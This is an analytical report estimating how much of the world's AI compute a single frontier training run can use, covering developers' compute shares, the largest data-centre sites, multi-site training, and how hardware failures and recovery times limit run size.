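### How much research compute goes to one run

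Final training runs, which produce the models that developers release, take a small part of R&D compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million. It gives 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D spending when they listed on the stock exchange. The companies spent the rest on experiments, generating training data and training models they never released.

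Denain and Wu expected developers behind the frontier to spend higher percentages on final runs, because they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The percentages measure spending, and final runs account for a larger share of operations because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

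The concentration should be the fraction of chips a run uses while it is active, because the run-compute equation already multiplies by duration. The 10% figure is an average over a year, so it is the wrong value to use. A run that takes 30% of a developer's R&D chips for four months accounts for 10% of a year's R&D compute.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024, probably between May and September. OpenAI's compute grew from about 100,000 to 390,000 H100 equivalents that year, so it had around 200,000 in the middle of the run. The run therefore used 20% to 50% of OpenAI's compute. With a research share of 74%, that is 27% to 68% of its research compute. The run also used about 2% to 4% of the compute installed worldwide at the time.

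A developer can choose to give a run a much smaller share of its compute. OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of GPT, but it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI points out that this left OpenAI with more compute relative to the size of its runs, so it could scale up a later run very quickly.

A developer is unlikely to put nearly all of its compute into one run, though. If it stopped its experiments for several months, it would have few new research results to use in its next model. It may also have several types of chips. Anthropic uses Trainium chips, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and Trainium2 probably made up a little under half of its compute at the end of 2025. If a run has to use one type of chip, that alone would keep Anthropic from putting much more than half of its compute into one run.

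### Epoch AI's premises in 2024

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast gave one run a far larger part of the world's compute. Epoch AI assumed that a single developer would hold 10% to 40% of the stock. For its central estimate it used Google, which it thought had 33% at the start of 2024. It then assumed that the developer would use 80% of its compute for training, all of it in one run:

0.33 × 0.80 × 1 ≈ 26%

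Its range for this share was 16% to 40%. Applied to its forecast of chip production, these premises implied a run using 100 million H100e and 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which takes about 130 days at 40% utilisation. The estimates ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100e and from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The same forecast gives 100 million H100e both as the allotment of a single run and, in a separate calculation, as world production. Epoch AI reached the production figure by calculating what it would take to continue the existing trend in training compute, which pointed to a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. That run needs 16 to 20 million H100e for six months. If one developer can get at most 20% of the chips produced, the world has to make about 100 million. Mistaking this total for the run's own allotment would overstate the trend run about fivefold.

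If a training run uses 100 million H100e and that is 26% of the world's stock, the total stock is about 385 million. That is close to the 360 million that would be installed on 1 January 2030 if sales doubled every year. Epoch AI's estimate of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP therefore depends much more on its assumptions about how the stock is divided than on an optimistic view of chip production.

The 33% figure was too high because it was based on all of Google's chips, including those serving cloud customers and advertising, rather than only those available to its AI laboratory. Measured by use, the leading developer had 11% to 15% of world compute at the end of 2025, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range of 10% to 40%.

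The 80% figure comes from assuming that training compute grows fourfold in 2030 and that serving last year's models takes as much compute as training them did. A developer that used one unit of compute for training in 2029 would then need four units for training and one for serving in 2030, so four-fifths would go to training. If training compute only doubled, the share would be two-thirds.

OpenAI's experience contradicts the argument, because its compute grew fourfold in 2025 but research used only about 50% of it. User demand is the likely reason, since Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A developer short of capacity gives up revenue whenever it moves a chip from serving users to training.

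Epoch AI replied that a developer can use a new cluster for training first and move it to serving users later. If a developer's compute doubles every year, half of it is less than a year old, so one run could use up to half of the total without taking chips away from existing customers. But customers would then get no added capacity for a year, and Anthropic was already short of capacity in 2026.

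With the evidence from 2024 and 2025 in place of Epoch AI's premises, the leading developer's run share comes to between 1.5% and 5%:

low: 0.11 × 0.5 × 0.27 ≈ 1.5%

high: 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.68 ≈ 5%

### Whether two developers could take most of the compute

The developer's share could rise a great deal by 2030. Epoch AI worked through a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% in five:

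20% × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 84%

Epoch AI offered this as a naive illustration, and the last steps are hard to believe. To go from 63% to 84% in the fifth year, the two companies would need 95% of the compute the world added that year. If the world total only doubled, they would need 105%, which would mean taking over chips that other companies were already using.

The table applies the same method to a run starting on 1 January 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic begin with 18% at the end of 2025, from the estimates above, and the world's stock doubles in 2029.

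| How much faster the two grow than the world | Combined share, January 2030 | Each, if equal | Part of new compute they need in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 27% | 13% | 29% |
| 20% a year | 38% | 19% | 44% |
| 33% a year | 58% | 29% | 72% |

In 2026 the two developers seem to be gaining share even faster than in the last row. Patel expected each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by December, which would be roughly 6 million H100e at about 1.2 million per gigawatt of Blackwell chips. The world should have about 41 million H100e installed by then, so their combined share would be near 30%. The true figure may be lower because data centres often open late. The pace cannot last another three years, because their combined share would pass 100%.

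### What speeds or stops consolidation

Revenue has driven the gains so far. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, faster than OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, under contracts of up to 20 years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion and the company's money on hand at $131 billion. Renting a gigawatt for a year costs $10 billion to $13 billion, so the money on hand alone could rent 10 to 13 gigawatts for a year.

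Competitors can also rent out their compute. In 2026 SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. The site has about 300,000 H100e, half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. By October the two companies had signed deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. A developer that falls behind may earn more from renting out its chips than from training on them, and such deals give the leaders more compute without any new chip production.

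Google and Meta have less reason to sell. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its competitors and could put their own needs first. Meta has started renting compute in addition to the chips it owns, and in 2025 it signed cloud deals with Google, CoreWeave and Nebius worth about $27 billion. Because several rich companies are bidding for the same scarce chips, a small increase in share can become very expensive.

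To rely less on its suppliers, Anthropic has begun leasing data centres that partners will build and manage for it, and will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. This gives it more control over the chips but does not remove the financial risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that the company must pay for its compute while its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company. A developer that expects growth to slow has to stop adding compute commitments well before its revenue stops rising.

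Much of the cloud capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic do not have is already promised to other customers under long contracts, so the two companies would have to wait for it or buy those customers out. A leading developer's own long contracts also make it hard for its share to fall quickly, since it has already reserved the chips.

Antitrust law is a weaker obstacle to renting compute than to gaining it through a merger. If two leading developers merged, they could combine their compute immediately, but competition authorities in the United States and Europe would almost certainly examine the deal. A contract to rent chips does not normally transfer control of a company, so merger rules rarely apply. In 2024 and 2025, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships Amazon and Google each had with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation.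 Authorities could still act against exclusive contracts that shut rivals out, though such cases usually take years.

The table gives a range for 2030 if developers stay separate. The central value for the developer's share assumes that the leader's share rises from about 15% at the end of 2026 to 20%. The other two central values are OpenAI's research share in 2025 and the middle of the range for GPT-4.5.

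| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's share | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| Research share | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| Concentration | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Run share | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |

The low and high columns are extreme because all three values would have to be low or high together. A developer with 30% of the world's compute would probably have got it by serving a huge number of customers, which makes a research share of 70% less likely. Even the high column is well below Epoch AI's 26%.

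A government could push the run share above this range by directing several developers to work together. In the United States, the Defense Production Act already lets the president put defence orders ahead of commercial ones. The five developers in Epoch AI's data used 38% to 51% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If a joint project had taken half of that for one run, its run share would have been 19% to 25%, close to what Epoch AI assumed a single company could reach. The project would still have to move chips away from paying customers and connect data centres that their owners had designed separately.

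## The largest training clusters compared with annual output

Developers spread their compute over many sites, but most training runs use only one. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e in total. The largest site it used, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta, had about 370,000, which the two companies shared.

### Clusters, sites and fleets

A cluster is a group of accelerators with connections fast enough for them to work together on one training run. Epoch AI instead counts data centres, defining each as a building or group of buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, with the same hardware owner or operator. A campus of several buildings counts as one data centre even if no network joins them. In this section, a site is a data centre as Epoch AI defines it, and a fleet is all the compute one developer uses.

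A site's total compute is an upper limit on what a run there can use, because several companies may share the site. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site in late 2026, serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes coding software.

In December 2025, the largest site each developer used was equivalent to about 21% of OpenAI's fleet, 39% of Anthropic's and 45% of SpaceXAI's. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research, so a training run filling its largest site, in Atlanta, would have taken 43% of its research compute. That is within the 27% to 68% estimated for GPT-4.5, so relying on a single site did not yet force OpenAI to make its runs unusually small.

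### The largest site each year

The table compares the largest site near the end of each year with that year's sales and with the world's operating stock at year-end, assuming installation takes one quarter. The 2026 sales and stock are projections.

| Year | Largest site | Site's compute (H100e) | World sales (H100e) | Site ÷ sales | Site ÷ operating stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Tesla's H100 cluster | 10,000 | 1.3 million | 0.8% | 1.0% |
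| 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 5.2 million | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 13.5 million | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.475 million | 32 million | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The 2023 row has the weakest evidence. Epoch AI's record of the largest sites starts in August 2024, so the Tesla figure comes from an older list of clusters, reproduced in *Power & grid demand*. Google may well have had a larger site in 2023, since its site in Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000 H100e by August 2024.

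The sales figure for 2025 is better supported. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia's fourth-quarter sales at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total for the designers it covers. That implies a total of about 4.5 million for the quarter, close to the 4.4 million used in the annual estimate.

The largest site's share of annual sales has stayed at a few per cent but more than doubled between 2024 and 2026. Part of that rise depends on when the share is measured. When Colossus 1 opened in September 2024, only about 3.5 million H100e were operating worldwide, so it had 2.8% of the stock. Its share fell below 2% by January 2025, then jumped again when the site doubled in size. New Carlisle, Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana, had 2.9% of the stock in December 2025, and Colossus 2 had nearly 4% in late November 2026.

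The estimates are too rough to show whether the increase in 2026 is real. Epoch AI expects its figures for record sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time, which would put the 2026 ratio to sales between 3.5% and 6.0%. It may also have missed a large site outside the United States, although the Chinese sites it has found are much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's compute, or about as much as Colossus 1 had when it opened.

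### Which sites reached their planned size

Epoch AI published forecasts for individual sites in June 2026. The table compares them with its estimates from late November.

| Site | Forecast in June (H100e) | Late November (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by 1 July | 1.475 million |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 1.0 million by 1 November | 1.02 million |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic) | 820,000 by 21 June | 818,000 |
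| Prometheus (Meta) | 1.0 million by 1 October | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft, OpenAI) | 740,000 by 14 June | 769,000 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 990,000 by 15 November | less than 769,000 |

Four of the six sites reached their forecast size. New Carlisle and Atlanta are weak tests, because Epoch AI made those forecasts only days before the target dates. Prometheus is well short of its forecast. Cedar Rapids is not among the five largest sites in November, so it must also be behind schedule, unless Epoch AI has revised its estimate of the operator's plans.

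Colossus 2 has also reached the size forecast for it a year earlier. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* expected it to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026. Elon Musk said in September that it was running 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 GPUs, or about 1.4 million H100e, according to 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026). He also said three additions of 220,000 GPUs each would follow by the end of December.

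If those 660,000 GPUs were all added to the site's existing ones, it would end the year with about 3.1 million H100e. At its current compute per watt, the computing hardware alone would need 2.6 gigawatts. But Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Colossus 2 will have only 1.5 gigawatts when SpaceXAI finishes it in 2027. It is more plausible that 660,000 GPUs, or 1.7 million H100e, is the site's total, which would be 5.2% of 2026 sales.

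Power is a poor proxy for compute in these rankings. In early November, New Carlisle had more power than Colossus 2 but less compute, because its Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt than the Nvidia Blackwells in Colossus 2.

### What happens if both trends continue

The compute of the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024 (doubling about every seven months), while chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year (doubling about every nine months). If both rates continued, the ratio of the largest site to annual sales would rise by about a third each year. The table compares that trend with the largest site for which Epoch AI gives a planned amount of compute.

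| End of year | World sales at 2.5× a year (H100e) | Largest site at 3.3× a year (H100e) | Ratio on trend | Largest planned site (H100e) | Ratio as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 80 million | 4.9 million | 6% | 3.5 million (Cedar Rapids) | 4.4% |
| 2028 | 200 million | 16 million | 8% | 3.7 million (Meta's Hyperion) | 1.9% |
| 2029 | 500 million | 53 million | 11% | – | – |

The planned sites do not suggest that the ratio will rise. The 4.4% for 2027 depends on Cedar Rapids, whose first stage already seems to be late. If Cedar Rapids slips into 2028, Google's Goodnight site in Texas would probably be the largest in 2027, with 2.0 million H100e, and the ratio would fall to 2.5%. Slower growth in chip sales would raise all these ratios. If sales only doubled each year from 2025, Cedar Rapids would equal 6.5% of sales in 2027.

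The figure for 2028 is probably too low. Epoch AI's site forecasts become less complete after April 2028, and they include only projects that have started construction. Developers can build a working data centre on empty land in under two years, so some sites that will open in late 2028 may not be under construction yet. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin could also overtake Hyperion. Epoch AI expects it to have 2.3 gigawatts of computing hardware by mid-2028, enough for about 5 million H100e if all its chips matched the efficiency planned for Hyperion. The true number would be lower because the first buildings already contain older chips.

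The 3.3-fold growth rate is uncertain because it rests on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors, most of the resulting rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. At the low end of that range, sites would grow more slowly than sales. Longer-run data suggest a slower rate than 3.3-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the 16-bit performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025.

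If that slower trend continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, equivalent to 20 million H100s at 16 bits. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* implies a world stock of about 400 million H100 equivalents, of which this would be 5%. The two projections therefore suggest that the ratio will change little.

Electricity is the main obstacle to a site that large. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that it would need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial facility uses. The closest proposal is Colossus 3 in Arizona, where SpaceX has requested up to 6 gigawatts. Filled with Rubin GPUs, it would have about 15 to 21 million H100e. The county has not approved the project, and Arizona's attorney general has asked the county to delay a vote due on 9 December. SpaceX cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades, and gas turbines may have to supply power in the meantime (Voltgrid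 News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026)).

### How much compute Grok 4 used

A site's size gives only an upper limit, so it helps to measure an actual run. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At the H100's 16-bit peak and 40% utilisation, with about 31.6 million seconds in a year:

one H100 for a year: 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.25 × 10²² FLOP

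Grok 4: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.25 × 10²² ≈ 40,000 H100-years

About 8 million H100e were operating worldwide in the first half of 2025, enough to supply 8 million H100-years in a year. Training Grok 4 therefore took about 0.5% of a year's world compute. If xAI had trained the model at 8 bits with the same utilisation, the run would have needed 20,000 H100-years, or 0.25%.

By contrast, Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100e from February 2025, or 2.5% of the operating stock. Most of the difference comes from the length of the run. At 16 bits, 200,000 H100s would complete 40,000 H100-years of work in 73 days, a fifth of a year. A run on all of Colossus 1 would therefore have used 2.5% of the world's compute while active, but only 0.5% averaged over a year. On half the chips, it would have taken 146 days and used 1.25% while active, with the same yearly average.

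The run-compute equation uses a training run's share while the run is active, not its yearly average. For GPT-4.5 that share was 2% to 4%, close to the largest site's share at the time.

### Larger runs since Grok 4

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. That is weak evidence that nobody has trained a larger model, because developers have disclosed little about their training compute since early 2025. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Eighteen months of growth at that rate would bring the largest run to about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, 11 times the compute used for Grok 4.

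The largest sites could support such a run. With 1.475 million H100e, 8-bit training and 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in about five days, not counting time lost to hardware failures. In 100 days it could perform 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. SpaceXAI would need the whole site for that, but it rents part of it to Anthropic.

Larger sites alone cannot keep training compute growing fivefold a year. If the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year, the remaining factor of 1.5 must come from longer runs, faster number formats, higher utilisation or runs that span several sites.

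### Training across several sites

In the simplest form of multi-site training, each site has a copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites then combine their updates so that the copies stay identical. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits, one set of updates is 2 terabytes, which a 10-terabit-per-second connection could carry in 1.6 seconds. That delay is tolerable if each training step takes 20 seconds. Developers can also combine updates less often, but the copies then diverge between exchanges, which may make training less effective.

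Google has the most obvious opportunity to train this way. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, describes Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, as spanning several campuses. Epoch AI's June figures put Google's sites in Omaha, Papillion, Lincoln and Council Bluffs at about 510,000 H100e in total, with 160,000 at the largest. Linking all four would roughly triple the compute one run could use. Google also serves cloud customers from these campuses, so the full total is unlikely to be available for training.

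Training across campuses was still uncommon in mid-2026, and companies had demonstrated it only below frontier scale, according to Epoch AI. Developers will need it more if individual sites grow more slowly than total chip production. If sales double every year, a run using 5% of the stock in January 2030 would need 18 million H100e. With Rubin GPUs, that would take 5 to 7 gigawatts, two to three times the expected power of Fairwater Wisconsin. A developer could link several sites to get that much compute instead of waiting for a single campus as large as Colossus 3.

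## Hardware failures and the usable size of a run

A run on 18 million H100e would need about two million Rubin GPUs. If each Rubin failed only as often as the H100s that trained Meta's Llama 3 model in 2024, one would fail about every 90 seconds. The run's progress would depend on how many other chips each failure stopped, and for how long.

### Why one failure can stop every chip

In synchronous training, the standard method, all the chips go through each step together. Groups of chips train copies of the model on different data, as they do in training across several sites, and average their updates before starting the next step.

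If one chip stops responding, the average is incomplete and all the others have to wait. The developer must replace the faulty part, restart the software on every chip, and load the last checkpoint, a saved copy of everything needed to continue. The run also has to repeat any work it did after that checkpoint.

If N chips fail independently, each at an average rate of λ failures per hour, then:

mean time between failures = 1 ÷ (N × λ)

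The largest Llama 3 model was trained on 16,384 H100s. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. That is about one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, or nearly six years of work by a single GPU. At the same rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 30 minutes, and a run on a million GPUs every 3 minutes.

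### Checkpoints and recovery time

Saving a checkpoint takes time, but saving less often means losing more work in each failure. Let c be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, t the time between checkpoints and M the mean time between failures. Saving uses c/t of the run's time. The average failure comes halfway between two checkpoints and wastes t/2 of work, so:

fraction of time lost = c/t + t/(2M)

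The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal. This gives the Young–Daly formula, named after the researchers who published versions of it in 1974 and 2006:

best interval = √(2cM), with a loss of √(2c/M)

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that Llama 3 needed about 2.5 seconds to save a checkpoint. The best interval between checkpoints was therefore about four minutes, with 2% of training time lost.

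This calculation leaves out the recovery time, R, between a failure and the moment training resumes. If failures come at random, the run is making progress only when no failure has happened in the last R minutes. The probability of that is e^(−R/M), so:

effective training time ≈ e^(−R/M) × (1 − √(2c/M))

The table uses Llama 3's failure rate and keeps the saving time at 2.5 seconds.

| H100s in the run | Time between failures | Best checkpoint interval | Effective training time, 10-minute recovery | Effective training time, 1-minute recovery |
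|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 4 minutes | 93% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 95 seconds | 68% | 92% |
| 1 million | 3 minutes | 30 seconds | 3% | 60% |

Llama 3's actual effective training time was over 90%, which fits the first row.

If recovering from each failure takes ten minutes, a million GPUs would get less done than 100,000. Ignoring checkpoints, the useful work per hour is proportional to N × e^(−RλN), where N is the number of GPUs, R is the recovery time and λ is the failure rate per GPU. This is highest when N = 1/(Rλ). With a ten-minute recovery, that is 300,000 H100s, which would make progress only 37% of the time. Cutting recovery to one minute raises the best size to 3 million.

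Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures will not limit training. It estimates that saving a checkpoint would take as long as the time between failures only at about 70 million GPUs, or 560 million if the checkpoints stay in GPU memory. Those limits are much too high for a synchronous run, because they are based on the time needed to save a checkpoint rather than the much longer time needed to restart.

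### Failure rates in practice

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of jobs on two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s in total. In jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs, the time between failures was inversely proportional to the number of GPUs, as the formula predicts. But one cluster had 6.5 failures per thousand servers per day and the other only 2.3, although they had the same basic design. The rate on the first cluster ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 during the study, so a single failure rate is a rough guide even for one cluster.

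Later runs have lost less time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that finds and replaces faulty machines automatically. With it, a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs reached an effective training time of up to 97%. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% to 97% for a Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs.

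| Training run | GPUs | GPU-hours per interruption | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 51,000 | over 90% |
| Large jobs on Meta's first research cluster | 2,048–4,096 | 30,000 | about 90% |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | – | up to 97% |
| Later Meta run | about 32,000 | 83,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta at 100,000 GPUs, synchronous | 100,000 | 30,000 | 44% (calculated) |

The last two rows imply different failure rates per GPU. At the rate of the 32,000-GPU run, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues report one every 18 minutes. Hardware usually fails more often when it is new, which might explain part of the difference.

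They also put recovery at up to ten minutes, and subtract ten minutes from every 18 to get 44% of the time left for training. That would be right if failures came at regular intervals. But when failures are random, some strike while the run is still recovering from an earlier one, and these add less than ten minutes of downtime. The formula above therefore gives 57%, before checkpoint losses. With a failure every 50 minutes on average, it gives 82%.

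### What fails

Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in both the Llama 3 run and the later Meta run, but the main causes changed. In the Llama 3 run, faults in the GPUs and the links between them caused 30% of interruptions, and HBM caused 17%. In the later run, HBM was the largest cause at 23%, while faulty GPU computation had fallen to 7%. Devices on PCIe, the standard connection inside a server, caused 18%, partly because of a bug in the storage drives. Network switches and cables caused 5%.

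Networks become a bigger problem as clusters grow. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link between a server and a switch lasted five years on average, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first link failure in under half an hour. Some faults slow a run without stopping it. Slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and in synchronous training one slow connection can slow every chip. Such faults mostly reduce utilisation, so measurements of effective training time miss part of their effect.

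A few machines often cause many failures. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 servers that failed repeatedly but passed routine checks. Removing them cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) found that a few A100s caused over 90% of more than 38,000 memory errors of one type.

Silent data corruption is harder to deal with. A chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error, and the averaging step spreads the mistake to every copy of the model. A checkpoint saved afterwards may contain the mistake too. Corruption caused six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training (*LLM-PRISM* (2026)).

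In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them all to seven servers, and some investigations took several days. The total number of interruptions implies that the data cover about 74 days, so a new faulty server appeared roughly every 11 days. At that rate, a run with a million GPUs would have one about every eight hours. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the source of one case, so a run that large would need automatic detection.

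### Spare servers and faster restarts

The cheapest remedy is to keep tested spare servers ready. Epoch AI calculates that if a million-GPU cluster lost 20 eight-GPU servers an hour and each took a day to replace, the cluster would need 480 spares, or less than 0.4% of its servers. In ByteDance's tests on 16,384 GPUs, spares made recovery up to 11 times as fast.

Spares do not remove the other delays. Meta found that reconnecting all the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

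Developers can also keep checkpoints in the memory of other machines, which is faster than writing them to storage. ByteRobust saves a checkpoint after every training step, which slows training by less than 0.9%. Epoch AI estimates that copying each Llama 3 GPU's 4 GB of checkpoint data to four other GPUs would take about 0.3 seconds. The four copies would use 16 GB of HBM per GPU, a fifth of an H100's memory, though servers can keep copies in ordinary DRAM instead. A run still needs some checkpoints in permanent storage, because a power cut could erase every copy in memory.

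*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a test on 64 A100s in which recovery took 88 seconds, even with spares and in-memory checkpoints. Preparing the replacement and loading the checkpoint took 35 seconds, and repeating lost work took 53. The system the paper introduces keeps the current state of the model outside the training program, so a new program on the same GPU can continue almost from where the old one stopped. It recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpoint systems tested.

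This works only when the hardware is still usable after a failure. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which a restart on the same hardware fixed 23% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs, and another in which it fixed 73% on 256 GPUs. They tested their system on at most 72 GPUs. Its effective training time of over 95% at 131,072 GPUs comes from a simulation.

### Replicas that continue without a failed group

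At larger scale, it helps more to limit how many chips each failure stops. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,304 H100s in four buildings into 12 replicas, each with a full copy of the model. When one replica fails, the other 11 keep training on their shares of the data. The failed replica later copies the current model from a healthy one and rejoins.

The researchers tested this in one short test by deliberately stopping one of the 12 replicas. The whole run paused for about three minutes, then continued on 11 replicas at the normal speed per GPU. It paused again for roughly 100 seconds when the twelfth rejoined. Using replicas did not slow training in normal operation, and each GPU reached about 450 teraFLOP/s, or 45% of the H100's 16-bit peak.

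Salpekar and colleagues calculate that, with a failure every 18 minutes, this method would raise effective training time from 44% to 80%. They assume pauses totaling three minutes per failure, but the pauses in the test totaled nearly five, which would give 72%. A software bug and a feature that smooths power use added 90 seconds, so 80% is plausible once both are fixed.

Each replica has to hold the whole model, so using more replicas takes more memory. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas. Dropping a replica also changes how much data each training step uses, but experiments on 256 GPUs showed no clear loss of quality by the end of training.

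Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) makes the groups more independent. Each group, or learner, trains its own copy of the model and exchanges pieces of it in the background, without waiting for the others. The table shows the share of a cluster's time spent on useful work in DeepMind's simulations. "Elastic" means a synchronous run can continue on fewer chips after a short pause.

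| Simulated chips | Time between failures | Synchronous | Synchronous, elastic | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

The simulations assume that each chip fails once a year, nearly six times as often as in Llama 3's training run. At Llama 3's rate, the first row would represent about 860,000 chips. But the simulated system takes only tens of seconds to adjust after a failure, much less than the pauses Meta measured.

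DeepMind also trained real models under simulated failures. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained with eight learners and 1.2 million simulated chips, scored an average of 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training without failures. The largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters, so the effect on a frontier model is uncertain.

Doing the same calculations on several groups of chips takes more computation than any other protection against failures. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient version for clusters of up to 600,000 GPUs, but it still needs two to three times as much computation as training without duplication. That would leave at most half of the cluster's compute to advance the run, so it makes sense only if recovery is very slow.

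Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, is easier to protect from hardware failures. In an asynchronous system, many GPUs generate attempts separately, so one can fail without stopping the others. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of asynchronous reinforcement learning on 10,500 GB300 GPUs.

### Larger chips and racks

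Faster chips reduce the number of failures per unit of compute if they do not fail much more often than slower ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the number of chips in leading systems and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year, which together increased compute about 2.5-fold a year. If the failure rate per chip stayed constant, the number of failures would grow only about 1.6-fold a year.

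Newer chips may fail more often, though, because they contain more parts. A Rubin has two logic dies and 3.6 times as much HBM as an H100. In one production study cited by Kim and colleagues, H100s with 96 GB had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s with 40 GB. If a Rubin fails two to four times as often as an H100, it will still have 23% to 45% as many failures per unit of 8-bit compute. In 16-bit training, where a Rubin equals four H100s, the figure is 50% to 100%.

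A failure in a larger rack can take more chips out of use, even if larger racks don't cause more failures. Kokolis and colleagues expect racks like Nvidia's GB200 to make the whole rack the unit of repair, instead of one server. In Epoch AI's example of a million GPUs, withdrawing a 72-GPU rack for a day after each failure would raise the spare capacity needed from 0.4% to 3.5%. If technicians could replace one four-GPU tray while the rest of the rack kept working, the spare capacity needed would be 0.2%. Google already moves jobs away from an entire rack when one TPU in it fails, according to *Morphlux* (2025).

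### A run on two million Rubins

Meta's replica system would not work on two million GPUs without much shorter pauses. Even at the H100's failure rate, a GPU failure would occur about every 90 seconds, and each one would pause the whole run for three minutes. The replica groups would have to be independent enough for one to fail without stopping the others.

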